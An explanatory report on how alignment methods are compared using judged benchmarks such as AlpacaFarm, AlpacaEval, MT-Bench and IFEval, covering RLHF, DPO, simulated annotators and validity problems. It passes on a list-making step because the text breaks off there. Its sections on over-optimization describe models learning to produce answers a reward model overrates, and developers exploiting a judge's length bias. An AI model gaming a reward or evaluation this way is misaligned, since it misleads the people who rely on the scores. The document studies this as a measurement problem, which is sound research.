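# Benchmarks built from public instruction datasets and their validity for comparing alignment methods

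## What these benchmarks compare and how a judged comparison works

Language models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA are programs that continue text. An *alignment method* is any further training or prompting meant to make such a model follow instructions as people want. Researchers usually test a new method on a benchmark with three parts: a *test set* (a fixed list of prompts that every compared model must answer), a judge (a person or another language model), and a rule that turns the judgments into a score. Many of the prompts come from *instruction datasets*, which are public collections of user requests, usually with answers, assembled to train or test assistants.

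*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a judged comparison. The researchers put the same two questions to LLaMA-13B, which had only its initial training on text, and Vicuna-13B, the same model after further training on chat conversations. The first was a multiple-choice question about what happens to the money supply if the Federal Reserve buys bonds, and the second asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA repeated variations on "increasing the money supply", while Vicuna wrote short paragraphs on interest rates, inflation and employment. The researchers then showed both conversations to OpenAI's GPT-4, which picked Vicuna's and described it as accurate.

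GPT-4 chose Vicuna's answer, which was the better one, and almost anyone would have done the same. But the first example in that answer warns that bond purchases may raise interest rates, when they normally lower them. GPT-4 missed this error, and a benchmark records only which answer the judge chose.

The benchmark repeats this step over hundreds of prompts. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) used 805 and compared each tested model's answers with those of one fixed *baseline model*. The *win rate* is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the tested model's answer to the baseline's. Dubois and colleagues explicitly state the assumption behind this number: every answer to a prompt has some human reward that nobody observes directly, and each choice between two answers is a noisy sign of which has the higher reward.

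### From a pretrained model to an assistant

*Pretraining* teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over a huge body of text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that this is a different goal from following a user's instructions. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) gave instructions to a GPT-3 model that had only been pretrained, and it mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text that didn't stop at a sensible point.

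*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a language model further on example answers to instructions. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers to about 13,000 prompts. The model learns to imitate the examples, but they don't show which of two passable answers people would prefer.

A *reward model* supplies that information. Labelers rank several answers to the same prompt, and this separate model learns to give each answer a number, called a reward, that predicts the rankings. It usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of people preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

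*PPO*, short for proximal policy optimization, is a reinforcement learning algorithm. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO, which limits each update by removing the incentive to change the model too much in one step. For language models, researchers also penalize total drift from the SFT model, because the reward model is unreliable on answers unlike those it was trained on. The sequence of SFT, reward model and PPO is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). On prompts from OpenAI's customers, labelers preferred the resulting model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time. Adding a few worked examples to GPT-3's prompt lowered that figure to 71%.

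*Best-of-n sampling* does not change the model's weights. The SFT model generates n answers to a prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest reward-model score. Dubois and colleagues set n to 1,024, so each answer the user gets requires generating about a thousand.

*Prompting without training* does not need a reward model. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) introduced URIAL, which places a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) and as few as three fixed example exchanges before every user request. A judge sees only the finished answers, so one benchmark can compare URIAL with PPO even though the two procedures have almost nothing in common.

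### Direct preference optimization

*DPO*, or direct preference optimization, comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It learns from the same pairs of better and worse answers as a reward model, but it trains the language model on them directly, with neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It belongs with PPO to *preference optimization*, the family of methods that train on judgments of which of two answers is better. Its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

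$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \operatorname{average}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)
$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the labeler preferred, and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. The average is over all such triples in the training data. The ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the answer's probability under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model from which training started. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A larger constant $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference.

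The formula follows from the objective that PPO maximizes. The model that maximizes reward minus $\beta$ times the drift from the reference model gives each response its reference probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term takes a lot of computation, but it cancels because Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. What remains is the expression inside $\sigma$.

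At the start of training, both ratios equal 1, so the expression inside $\sigma$ is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, with $\beta = 0.1$, the expression rises to about 0.139 and the loss falls to about 0.626. Each training step raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones and gives the most weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate.

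### Where the prompts and preferences come from

Five public datasets recur in this literature, most of them built to train models. *Self-Instruct* is the clearest example of a dataset with separate training and test parts. Wang and colleagues wanted training instructions without the cost of human writers, so they wrote 175 seed tasks and had GPT-3 invent more from samples of them, keeping a new instruction only if it differed enough from those already in the pool. This produced about 52,000 instructions, but in a check of 200, the instruction, input and answer were all valid in only 54%. For testing, the same researchers wrote another 252 tasks by hand, modeled on what people might want from an assistant, such as help with email or code. Other researchers later used those 252 tasks in their own test sets.

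Human feedback data was also scarce, because companies mostly kept it private. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) is an open alternative with 161,443 messages in 35 languages. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts, played the assistant and ranked one another's replies. Anthropic's *helpful and harmless* data is older and came from the company's own training effort. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the more helpful and honest reply. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the *more harmful* reply, so a preference there has the opposite meaning. Both halves were meant for training preference models, Anthropic's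 term for reward models.

ShareGPT was a website where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT, and it wasn't designed for research. The Vicuna Team (2023) gathered about 70,000 of these conversations to fine-tune LLaMA. The requests therefore come from real users, but only those who chose to share their conversations, and ChatGPT wrote the answers.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built the UltraFeedback dataset from 63,967 instructions taken from six public datasets, 20,000 of them sampled from ShareGPT. They collected four answers to each instruction from a pool of 17 models, and GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. This made large-scale preference data affordable for small laboratories. It also lets a researcher train a model on GPT-4's preferences and then use GPT-4 to judge the test. A higher win rate may then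 partly reflect a closer match to those preferences.

### Grading without an answer key

Older benchmarks check short answers against a key. MMLU, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions that a program can mark. Zheng and colleagues found that such tests barely distinguish a pretrained model from the chat model trained from it, although users strongly prefer the chat model. A request such as "write a travel blog post about Hawaii" has no key. Thousands of good posts are possible and they share few words, so overlap with one reference answer, which ROUGE and BLEU calculate, is a poor measure of quality. Some requests are hard even for people to mark. Wang and colleagues judged that ordinary crowdworkers could not grade many of their 252 tasks, such as converting a sentence of formal logic into plain language, so they had the people who wrote the tasks grade the answers.

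In *pairwise judging*, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Most people find this easier than giving a mark, and no one has to define what a 7 means. But the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten models to 1,225 for fifty. If each model is instead compared with a fixed baseline model, a new model needs only one comparison per prompt, but every score depends on the choice of baseline.

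Chatbot Arena collects pairwise judgments from the public. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, votes, and only then learns which models they were. Zheng and colleagues collected about 30,000 votes in its first month. The site has no test set because users bring their own prompts. Researchers often treat its ranking as the one a cheaper benchmark should reproduce.

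*Scoring on a scale* gives each answer a separate mark. It is inexpensive and allows comparisons between models whose answers were never judged side by side, but two answers of slightly different quality can easily get the same mark, and the marks may shift when the judge is replaced. In an early example, the Vicuna Team had GPT-4 mark answers to 80 questions, each out of 10. Vicuna's total was 638 against ChatGPT's 693, and the team advertised "90%* ChatGPT quality", with a footnote calling the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". The ratio has no clear meaning because the scale doesn't define what zero points or half the points represent.

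A third approach uses a program to check the answer instead of judging its quality. IFEval, introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), contains 541 prompts built from 25 types of instruction that code can verify, such as writing 450 to 500 words, using no commas, or putting the whole output in JSON format. Designing the checks still takes some judgment. A model told to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" may put the sentence in bold, and the added asterisks break an exact match. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a strict score and a loose one. The loose check passes an answer if it complies either as written or after the program strips such formatting, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of prompts under the strict check and 79.3% under the loose one.

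Anyone can rerun such a test and get the same marks for the same answers. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) lists several successors, including IFBench and FollowBench, which add more kinds of constraint and combine them. But these programs can't verify an instruction like "write with a funny tone", and when they can verify a constraint, they don't check the rest of the answer. For example, one IFEval prompt is about who built the first artificial ice rink, with a limit of 487 words. The program only counts the words, so a short answer passes even if it gives the wrong name.

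### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how far repeated or independent judgments of the same answers agree. A word-counting program is reliable almost by definition, but people are less so. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of comparisons, where coin flips would give 50%.

*Validity* is how well a score supports the conclusion drawn from it, and high reliability does not guarantee it. For example, crowdworkers in the same project often preferred replies with web links that did not work. If every worker had preferred those replies, they would have agreed perfectly, but their preferences would still have been bad evidence of honesty.

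Psychologists developed most of the vocabulary for this because they also measure things that can't be observed directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies it to language models. A test has content validity if its tasks cover all the important parts of what it is supposed to measure. A test set with no coding requests lacks content validity as a measure of general helpfulness. A test has convergent validity if its results correlate with those of other tests of the same thing, and discriminant validity if they don't correlate with something unrelated. A win rate that rose whenever answers got longer, with no gain in content, would lack discriminant validity.

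Benchmarks meant to measure how good an assistant is don't always converge on the same training set. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compared ways of picking a small, high-quality subset of instruction data for fine-tuning. The selected subsets did well on benchmarks of knowledge and answer quality, but training on the full data was consistently better on IFEval. These benchmarks probably measure different things, so "better at following instructions" is ambiguous unless we specify the test.

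### Ranking models and comparing methods

People use these benchmarks to rank finished models and to decide which of two training methods is better when all else is equal. This report is about the second use, which is much more demanding.

Finished models differ in size, pretraining data, fine-tuning data and method. The gaps between them are often large enough for a crude judge to detect. For example, GPT-4 preferred Vicuna to LLaMA and to Alpaca, another fine-tuned LLaMA, on more than 90% of the Vicuna Team's questions. Such a ranking can't show that the method caused the gap, because any other difference might explain it. Comparing methods requires holding the other factors fixed. Dubois and colleagues started six methods from the same SFT model, built on LLaMA 7B, and found that PPO raised the SFT model's win rate from 44% to 55%.

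That was a large effect. Many papers report gains of only a few points, and two points on 805 prompts is about 16 answers. Judging errors can seriously distort differences this small. Errors that fell evenly on both methods would only make the difference harder to detect, but alignment methods change features such as length, tone and formatting, which judges may respond to for the wrong reasons. A judge that prefers long answers will favor whichever method lengthens them. A larger test set does not remove this bias, because it only makes the biased result more precise.

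Even without a judge, which method does better can depend on the size of the model and the choice of test problems. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared training losses in about 240 runs on one model family, with shared code and data, and graded the results by exact match on mathematics problems with known answers. Li ran five of the methods at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. At the smaller size, SFT came first and SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model, came last. At the larger size, SimPO came first and SFT last. Li trained the larger models with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, but in a check at 3 billion parameters this made little difference. The choice of test problems mattered as much as model size. Among the 1.5-billion-parameter models, the best and worst methods differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K, the set of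 school problems that supplied the training data, but by only 0.54 points on the harder MATH benchmark.

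## AlpacaFarm: a test set assembled from five public datasets

In early 2023, a research group that wanted to compare alignment methods had to pay people both to produce preference pairs for training and to judge every trained model. Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm so that prompted language models could do both jobs. They meant it as a simulator in which researchers could test methods cheaply before training the best one on human preferences. Its models could be mediocre, as long as the methods ranked in the same order as they would with people.

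The training data, unlike the test prompts, came from the 52,000 instructions with answers that the same group had used to make the chatbot Alpaca from LLaMA 7B in March 2023. For AlpacaFarm they fine-tuned LLaMA 7B again, on only 10,000 of these examples, to make SFT 10k, the model from which every alignment method started. They used another 10,000 instructions for preference pairs, with both answers sampled from SFT 10k, and 20,000 more for methods like PPO that need prompts but no labels.

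### The 805 prompts

The Alpaca demo was open to the public in the week of March 13, 2023, and Dubois and colleagues said in a talk on the project that it received about 300,000 user queries. The demo's terms of use did not allow them to publish these queries, so they used the queries to guide how they combined prompts from five public test sets.

| Source | Prompts | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|
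| Self-Instruct | 252 | 31% |
| Open Assistant | 188 | 23% |
| Koala | 156 | 19% |
| Anthropic's helpful set | 129 | 16% |
| Vicuna | 80 | 10% |

Koala is a dialogue model from another research group. The other four sources appeared in the previous section. Typical prompts include requests for the causes of the Great Depression, help with handwriting, and a rap version of Martin Luther King's most famous speech. About a quarter of the prompts, all from Self-Instruct, include a separate input with the instruction, such as a sentence to rewrite.

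Dubois and colleagues give no rule for deriving these proportions from the demo queries. They included all 252 of Self-Instruct's hand-written tasks and all 80 of the Vicuna Team's questions, so the sizes of the original test sets probably mattered at least as much as the queries did. Researchers wrote nearly a third of the prompts, which is a little odd for a test set that imitates public use. These prompts may also be the least informative. In *AlpacaEval*, the leaderboard that grew out of AlpacaFarm, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) later tested how well 80 prompts from each source separated models of different quality, and Self-Instruct's separated them least.

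To check the mix, Dubois and colleagues picked 200 demo queries by hand, leaving out those that contained personal information, were toxic or unsafe, or asked the chatbot about itself. They then computed win rates for 11 systems on these queries and on the 805 public prompts. The two sets of win rates had an r² of 0.97, but the systems ranged from plain LLaMA to GPT-4, and a range that wide makes a high r² easy to get. The rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the systems, was 0.90. These results are good evidence that the public prompts can stand in for simple demo queries, but they don't validate the simulated judges, because the same judges scored both sets.

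### Simulated annotators

AlpacaFarm has 13 of these judges, called *simulated annotators*. Each is an OpenAI model with its own prompt. Five use GPT-4, four use ChatGPT, and four use Davinci003, an older model that OpenAI had trained with PPO. Davinci003 is also the baseline model, because it performed about as well as the models under test. The prompts differ in the number of worked examples and the format required for the verdict. Two of the GPT-4 prompts also include an instruction about length, one to prefer long answers and the other to prefer short ones.

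Dubois and colleagues introduced these differences deliberately to mimic crowdworkers, who disagree with each other and sometimes with their own earlier choices. They sampled the verdicts with enough randomness that one simulated annotator could judge the same pair differently on a second try. They also shuffled the order of the two answers, since the models tended to pick whichever came first. ChatGPT sometimes didn't choose between the answers, so they made words like "Neither" and "Both" less likely in its output.

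For the preference pairs used in training, they went further and flipped 25% of the labels. In practice they replaced half of the labels with coin tosses. A toss gives the wrong label half the time, so this amounts to a 25% flip rate, and it halves the number of labels they had to buy. They left the flips out of testing. If a model's true win rate is $w$, flipping a quarter of the verdicts turns it into

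$$
w' = 0.75\,w + 0.25\,(1-w) = 0.25 + 0.5\,w
$$

A win rate of 60% would become 55%, and one of 40% would become 45%. On average, the models would stay in the same order, but the gaps between them would halve, so flips would only make differences harder to detect.

### The crowdworkers and the cost

The human judges came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Five student authors judged the same answer pairs and picked 25 on which most of them agreed. They gave these to 34 applicants and hired the 16 who agreed with them more than 70% of the time. The workers' guidelines were to consider whether an answer was helpful, natural and accurate, but to make the final choice by personal preference.

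The number of workers is not entirely clear. Sixteen qualified, and the researchers later dropped one whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time, which leaves 15. Yet in discussing limitations, they say the human validation rests on 13 crowdworkers. The paper does not explain the difference. Perhaps two of the 15 did none of that work, or perhaps someone confused the workers with the 13 simulated annotators. Dropping a worker for disagreeing with GPT-4 is also slightly awkward in a study of how well GPT-4 agrees with people, although someone who matches it half the time may well be clicking at random.

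Human judgments cost $300 per 1,000 pairs, so the preference data cost about $3,000 and each test of a model on the 805 prompts cost $242. The simulated annotators cost $12 per 1,000 pairs in testing, or about $10 for the same test, and $6 per 1,000 pairs in training, where half of the labels were random. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2023) advertised that the whole process could be simulated in 24 hours for $200.

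### Agreement with the human majority

Four workers judged the same pair of answers for about 650 of the prompts. Dubois and colleagues compared each worker's choice with the majority of the other three and found 66% agreement. The simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three workers 65% of the time, so they predict the majority's choice on a single pair about as well as a fourth worker does.

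This is less impressive than it sounds, because 66% is easy to approach. Li, Zhang and colleagues ran the same comparison on a rule that always picks the longer answer, and it agreed with the majority 62.2% of the time, against 65.7% for a worker. Agreement on single pairs therefore barely distinguishes a careful judge from a rule based only on length. The difference is clearer in the ranking of whole models, where the length rule had a correlation of only 0.27 with the human ranking, although this figure covers just nine models.

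Workers preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, and simulated annotators preferred it 64% of the time. When only one answer contained a list, workers chose it 69% of the time and simulated annotators 63%. Dubois and colleagues counted this similarity as a success because they wanted to reproduce what workers choose. AlpacaFarm was not built to test whether workers choose well.

### The simulated and human rankings

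The main validation ran each method through two pipelines. One trained it on simulated preferences and had simulated annotators judge the result, while the other used human preferences and crowdworkers. The two PPO win rates below therefore belong to two different models. For models the researchers did not train, marked with an asterisk, only the judge differs.

| Method or model | Simulated win rate (%) | Human win rate (%) |
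|---|---|---|
| GPT-4* | 79.0 | 69.8 |
| ChatGPT* | 61.4 | 52.9 |
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| DPO | 46.8 | not tested |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| SFT 52k | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| SFT 10k | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| Quark | 35.6 | not tested |
| Binary reward conditioning | 32.4 | not tested |
| Davinci001* | 24.4 | 32.5 |
| LLaMA 7B* | 11.3 | 6.5 |

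Most of these numbers have a standard error of about 1.7 points. Ten systems have scores in both columns, and their order is the same in both except for two swaps between neighbors, which gives a rank correlation of 0.98.

Some of that agreement was easy to achieve, because almost any judge would put GPT-4 first and plain LLaMA last. Without the four models marked with an asterisk, the correlation is 0.94 and r² falls to 0.83. Two of the remaining six models are plain SFT. The other four are PPO, best-of-1024, expert iteration and binary FeedME, and they finished in the same order in both pipelines. Four methods would match a given order by chance one time in 24. This is some evidence that the simulator ranks alignment methods as people do, but it comes from only four methods.

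One of the two swaps is between the SFT models trained on 10,000 examples and on all 52,000. Crowdworkers preferred the first (44.3% against 40.7%), while the simulated annotators preferred the second (39.2% against 36.7%). Neither gap is large relative to the standard errors, so the safest reading of both columns is that five times as much SFT data made little difference.

The other swap is between PPO and ChatGPT. Crowdworkers put PPO slightly ahead, 55.1% to 52.9%, whereas in simulation ChatGPT led by almost 15 points. Dubois and colleagues do not believe that their 7B model is better than ChatGPT, and they attribute the human result to a length limit. Their own models could write at most 300 tokens, so they asked ChatGPT to stay under 1,000 characters. (For GPT-4 they give the limit as 1,000 characters in one place and 500 in another.) ChatGPT's answers then averaged 333 characters, while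 those of PPO models trained on human preferences averaged 683 after 40 training steps. The workers liked longer answers, so ChatGPT probably lost many comparisons because of the limit. Without it, ChatGPT scored 89% on AlpacaEval and the PPO model 44%, although the judge there was slightly different.

AlpacaFarm calls both swaps minor, which is too generous in ChatGPT's case. Simulated and human annotators judged the same ChatGPT answers, yet its win rate differed by 8.5 points between them. GPT-4's differed by 9.2. Both models had higher win rates with the simulated annotators. One possible reason is that nine of the 13 simulated annotators run on GPT-4 or ChatGPT, and the paper reports that such annotators tend to prefer answers from their own underlying model. This has little effect on a comparison between two versions of LLaMA, but it matters when a leaderboard lists them next to OpenAI's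 models.

### Results by method

Most of the improvement came from SFT, which raised LLaMA 7B's score from 6.5% to 44.3% with human judges. PPO added another 11 points, more than any other method.

Best-of-1024 came next among the methods that people judged. Much less sampling would have been enough, since picking the best of only 16 answers scored 51% with the crowdworkers. *Expert iteration* is meant to avoid sampling many answers for every request. It fine-tunes the SFT model on the best-of-n answers to a set of new prompts. This kept only part of the gain, finishing 3 points behind best-of-1024 in simulation and 5 points behind with people.

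*Binary FeedME* continues SFT on the preferred answer from each pair. In human evaluation it scored 37.9%, below the 44.3% of the model it started from. *Binary reward conditioning* trains on both answers, each prefixed with a marker showing whether the annotator preferred it, and puts the "good" marker in front of every request at test time. *Quark* uses similar markers but groups answers by reward-model score, and the version tested here trains only on the top group. Neither of these last two methods beat SFT 10k in simulation, so the researchers did not collect human judgments of them. This sensibly saved money, but it left the simulator's negative results for both methods unchecked.

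When Dubois and colleagues first published these results in 2023, DPO wasn't among the methods. The two methods that learned directly from preference pairs, binary FeedME and binary reward conditioning, had both failed to improve on SFT, and the researchers suggested that a separate reward model might be an important ingredient. They later added DPO, which has no separate reward model, and it tied with PPO at 46.8%. The suggestion is still in the revised paper, but the DPO result weakens it. The prompts and judges had not changed, but the original comparison had tested direct learning only through two weak methods.

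Among models that already answer sensibly, the win rate also can't show whether gains come from better content or from longer answers. SFT 10k's answers averaged 278 characters, those of best-of-16 averaged 565, and PPO's were longer still. Length alone is not enough to win, since plain LLaMA averaged 950 characters and lost almost every time. SFT 52k also wrote longer answers than SFT 10k, and the workers liked them less.

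One published example shows the problem. Asked "Who made Berlin?", SFT 10k answered in one sentence that the German people did. The PPO model trained on human preferences wrote a paragraph of city history that wrongly described Otto von Bismarck as a mayor. The PPO model trained on simulated preferences gave a made-up account of ancient tribes and a Roman conquest that gave the city the name "Berlinium". Dubois and colleagues say they can't tell whether their methods improved accuracy or knowledge.

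### What a single GPT-4 judge hid

A reward model only approximates the preferences it learned from. Training a language model to score higher on it usually improves the answers at first. Past some point, the language model mostly learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates, so the reward keeps rising while people like the answers less. This is called *over-optimization*. Best-of-n sampling has the same weakness, because the highest-scoring of 1,024 answers may be one that the reward model badly overrates.

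Over-optimization appeared with both human preferences and AlpacaFarm's noisy simulated ones. The win rate rose and then fell as PPO ran longer or best-of-n drew more samples. Dubois and colleagues repeated the experiment with a single GPT-4 prompt that supplied the training preferences and judged the results. This time the win rate never fell, and best-of-1024 scored far above PPO, although PPO had won by more than 4 points with human feedback. A researcher relying only on this GPT-4 judge would have picked the wrong method and seen no reason to stop optimizing.

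GPT-4 was a good judge by the usual standard, agreement with the human majority. With the single prompt, it agreed about as often as a crowdworker did, and the best GPT-4 prompt tested reached 68%. But its verdicts were too consistent. An individual GPT-4 verdict differed from the majority of its other verdicts on the same pair about 10% of the time, compared with 35% among crowdworkers. A reward model can learn such regular preferences quite accurately, which leaves few mistakes to exploit. Human labels are noisier, so the reward model makes more mistakes, and heavy optimization exploits them.

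A further experiment supports this explanation. Over-optimization appeared when the researchers flipped 25% of the single GPT-4 prompt's labels, and disappeared when they kept the pool of 13 annotators but removed the flips, so the random flips mattered more than the variety of judges. The researchers had also tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest that produced the decline. Since they adjusted the noise until over-optimization appeared, its appearance in the simulator is not an independent prediction. The warning about the single judge still holds because it rests on the comparison with human data.

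AlpacaFarm also reports how crowdworkers judged PPO models trained on simulated preferences. This may be the most important result for anyone reading a simulated win rate.

| Model | Human win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO trained on human preferences | 55 |
| PPO trained on the single GPT-4 prompt's preferences | 50 |
| SFT 10k, before any preference training | 44 |
| PPO trained on AlpacaFarm's noisy preferences | 43 |

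PPO with noisy preferences gained 10 points over SFT 10k in simulation, but the gain disappeared when humans judged the outputs. The single GPT-4 prompt produced a better model than the noisy preferences did, even though it had given the researchers a misleading ranking of methods.

Dubois and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between imitating human feedback faithfully and training a good model, which fits the simulator's purpose. They claimed only that the ranking of methods carries over when each method is retrained on human preferences. In many later papers, however, researchers train one model, report its win rate from a model judge, and treat the gain as an improvement that people would notice. AlpacaFarm's validation doesn't support that inference, and this table contains a case where it fails.

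### How far the validation reaches

All of the trained models started from LLaMA 7B. A different base model could change which method wins, as Li's later comparison at two model sizes showed for mathematics problems, but AlpacaFarm does not test this.

The prompts are simple and single-turn, and the 200 demo queries used to check them were no harder. The test set was therefore unlikely to reveal a method's gains in long conversations or difficult programming. Easy prompts also make weak models look better, and Li, Zhang and colleagues suspect that these prompts understate the gap between the best commercial models and open ones.

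Settings did not always carry over from simulation to human data. The best weight for PPO's penalty on drift from the SFT model, which directly affects over-optimization, was 0.02 with human preferences and 0.002 with simulated ones. Methods developed in the simulator therefore need to be tuned again on human data, and a method that is sensitive to its settings could look better or worse than it is.

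The design also assumes a judge much stronger than the models it judges. GPT-4 was clearly stronger than a 7B LLaMA in 2023, but AlpacaFarm notes that someone building a state-of-the-art model would have no such judge.

### From AlpacaFarm to AlpacaEval

Few researchers went on to use the full simulator, but the test spread as AlpacaEval, which the group released separately with a public leaderboard. AlpacaEval kept the 805 prompts, changing them only by merging the separate inputs into the instructions. Li, Zhang and colleagues replaced the 13 annotators with one GPT-4 prompt and removed the deliberate randomness, because repeated runs of a test should give the same result. They also raised the limit on answer length from 300 to 2,000 tokens and generated new Davinci003 answers without the old limit.

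These changes reversed a result. AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers had preferred the PPO model trained on human preferences to Davinci003 on 55% of prompts, but the same model won on only 41% in AlpacaEval. The baseline's answers and the judge both changed, so it's impossible to say how much each contributed.

Going back to a single GPT-4 prompt is reasonable for a test, because AlpacaFarm needed noise mainly to make *training* realistic. But the problem returns when the training preferences also come from GPT-4, as in UltraFeedback, a setup similar to the experiment that hid over-optimization. Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* included a warning that its judges may favor longer answers and models fine-tuned on the judges' own outputs.

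AlpacaEval 2.0 followed in January 2024, again with the same prompts. GPT-4 Turbo, a newer and cheaper version of GPT-4, became both the baseline and the judge. The judge now gave a probability instead of a plain choice, so a narrow preference counts for less than a clear one. Two months later, a correction for length became the default. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) explains that the original designers had not corrected for the bias toward longer answers because people showed the same bias in their data. Developers could exploit this bias once there was a leaderboard.

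The win rate of Alpaca 7B, listed as SFT 52k in AlpacaFarm's results, fell across the three versions on these 805 prompts, from 39.2% with AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators to 26.5% on the first AlpacaEval and 2.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 before correction for length. A score of 2.6% is equivalent to about 21 wins, which leaves very little room to distinguish two alignment methods applied to a model like this.

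## How prompts are chosen and where they overlap with training data

A benchmark's results depend on its prompts as well as on its judge and baseline model, because it can't measure an ability that none of its prompts require. The prompts are usually public, so they can end up in training data, and researchers can adjust a method until it does well on them. Benchmark builders usually write prompts themselves, merge existing test sets, or filter the logs of public chatbots.

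### Prompts written by researchers

Researchers wrote the 252 Self-Instruct tasks and the 80 MT-Bench questions by hand, which let them control what each test covers. Zheng and colleagues wrote ten MT-Bench questions in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, reasoning, math, coding, extracting information from a text, STEM and the humanities. Each question has a follow-up; for example, the model is told to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, and then to rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. The follow-up comes after the model's own first answer, so two models have different conversations by the second turn, and a poor first answer can spoil the second.

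Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) argue in *WildBench* that 80 examples are too few for a comprehensive test. Each math question makes up a tenth of the math score, so one unlucky answer can noticeably change it.

Hand-written prompts also reflect the habits of the people who wrote them. Wang and colleagues, with their labmates, wrote the 175 seed tasks for Self-Instruct's training data without reference to the test set, but the test tasks came from the same research group. The Alpaca team generated its training instructions from the same seeds. AlpacaFarm trained its models on those instructions and took 31% of its test prompts from the group that wrote the seeds. The shared source could help the models a little even if no test prompt appears in the training data.

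### Merged test sets and the weight of each source

Merging existing prompt sets takes little work and gives more variety. AlpacaFarm merged five sources. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* introduced just-eval-instruct, which has 1,000 instructions from nine existing datasets. About 42% come from AlpacaEval, 30% from LIMA (a small, carefully selected instruction dataset), and 8% from MT-Bench. The remaining 20% are safety prompts. The count of nine presumably treats the five sources merged into AlpacaEval as separate datasets.

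The builder of a merged set also decides how much each source counts, often without meaning to. If source $s$ supplies $n_s$ of the $N$ prompts and a method's win rate on that source is $w_s$, the ordinary win rate is

$$
W = \sum_s \frac{n_s}{N}\, w_s
$$

so a source counts in proportion to its size. To see how this can change a conclusion, take two imaginary methods on AlpacaFarm's 805 prompts. Method A wins 60% of the time on the 252 Self-Instruct prompts and 46% on each of the other four sources. Method B wins 50% everywhere.

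| Method | Self-Instruct (252) | Other four sources (553) | All prompts pooled | Equal weight per source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 46% | 50.4% | 48.8% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

A is ahead with pooling. If each source counts for a fifth instead, A's score is (60 + 4 × 46) / 5 = 48.8% and B is ahead. A leads whenever Self-Instruct has more than two sevenths (about 28.6%) of the weight. Its actual share is 31%, so A's lead depends on how many tasks Wang and colleagues happened to write.

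A lead of 0.4 points is only about three prompts, too small to mean much on its own. But collecting more prompts in the same proportions would not resolve the conflict between the two averages. Which one is right depends on the claim. For a claim about users of a public demo, the weights should match what those users ask for. Neither average supports the claim that A is a better method in general, and reporting the win rate for each source would be more informative.

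### Prompts filtered from user logs

Visitors to public chatbots supply huge numbers of prompts for free, but many are greetings, fragments or repeats. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard by filtering 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena:

1. They removed duplicates, conversations with more than one turn, and prompts in languages other than English.
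2. An embedding model converted each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a clustering algorithm grouped similar prompts into 4,000 topics.
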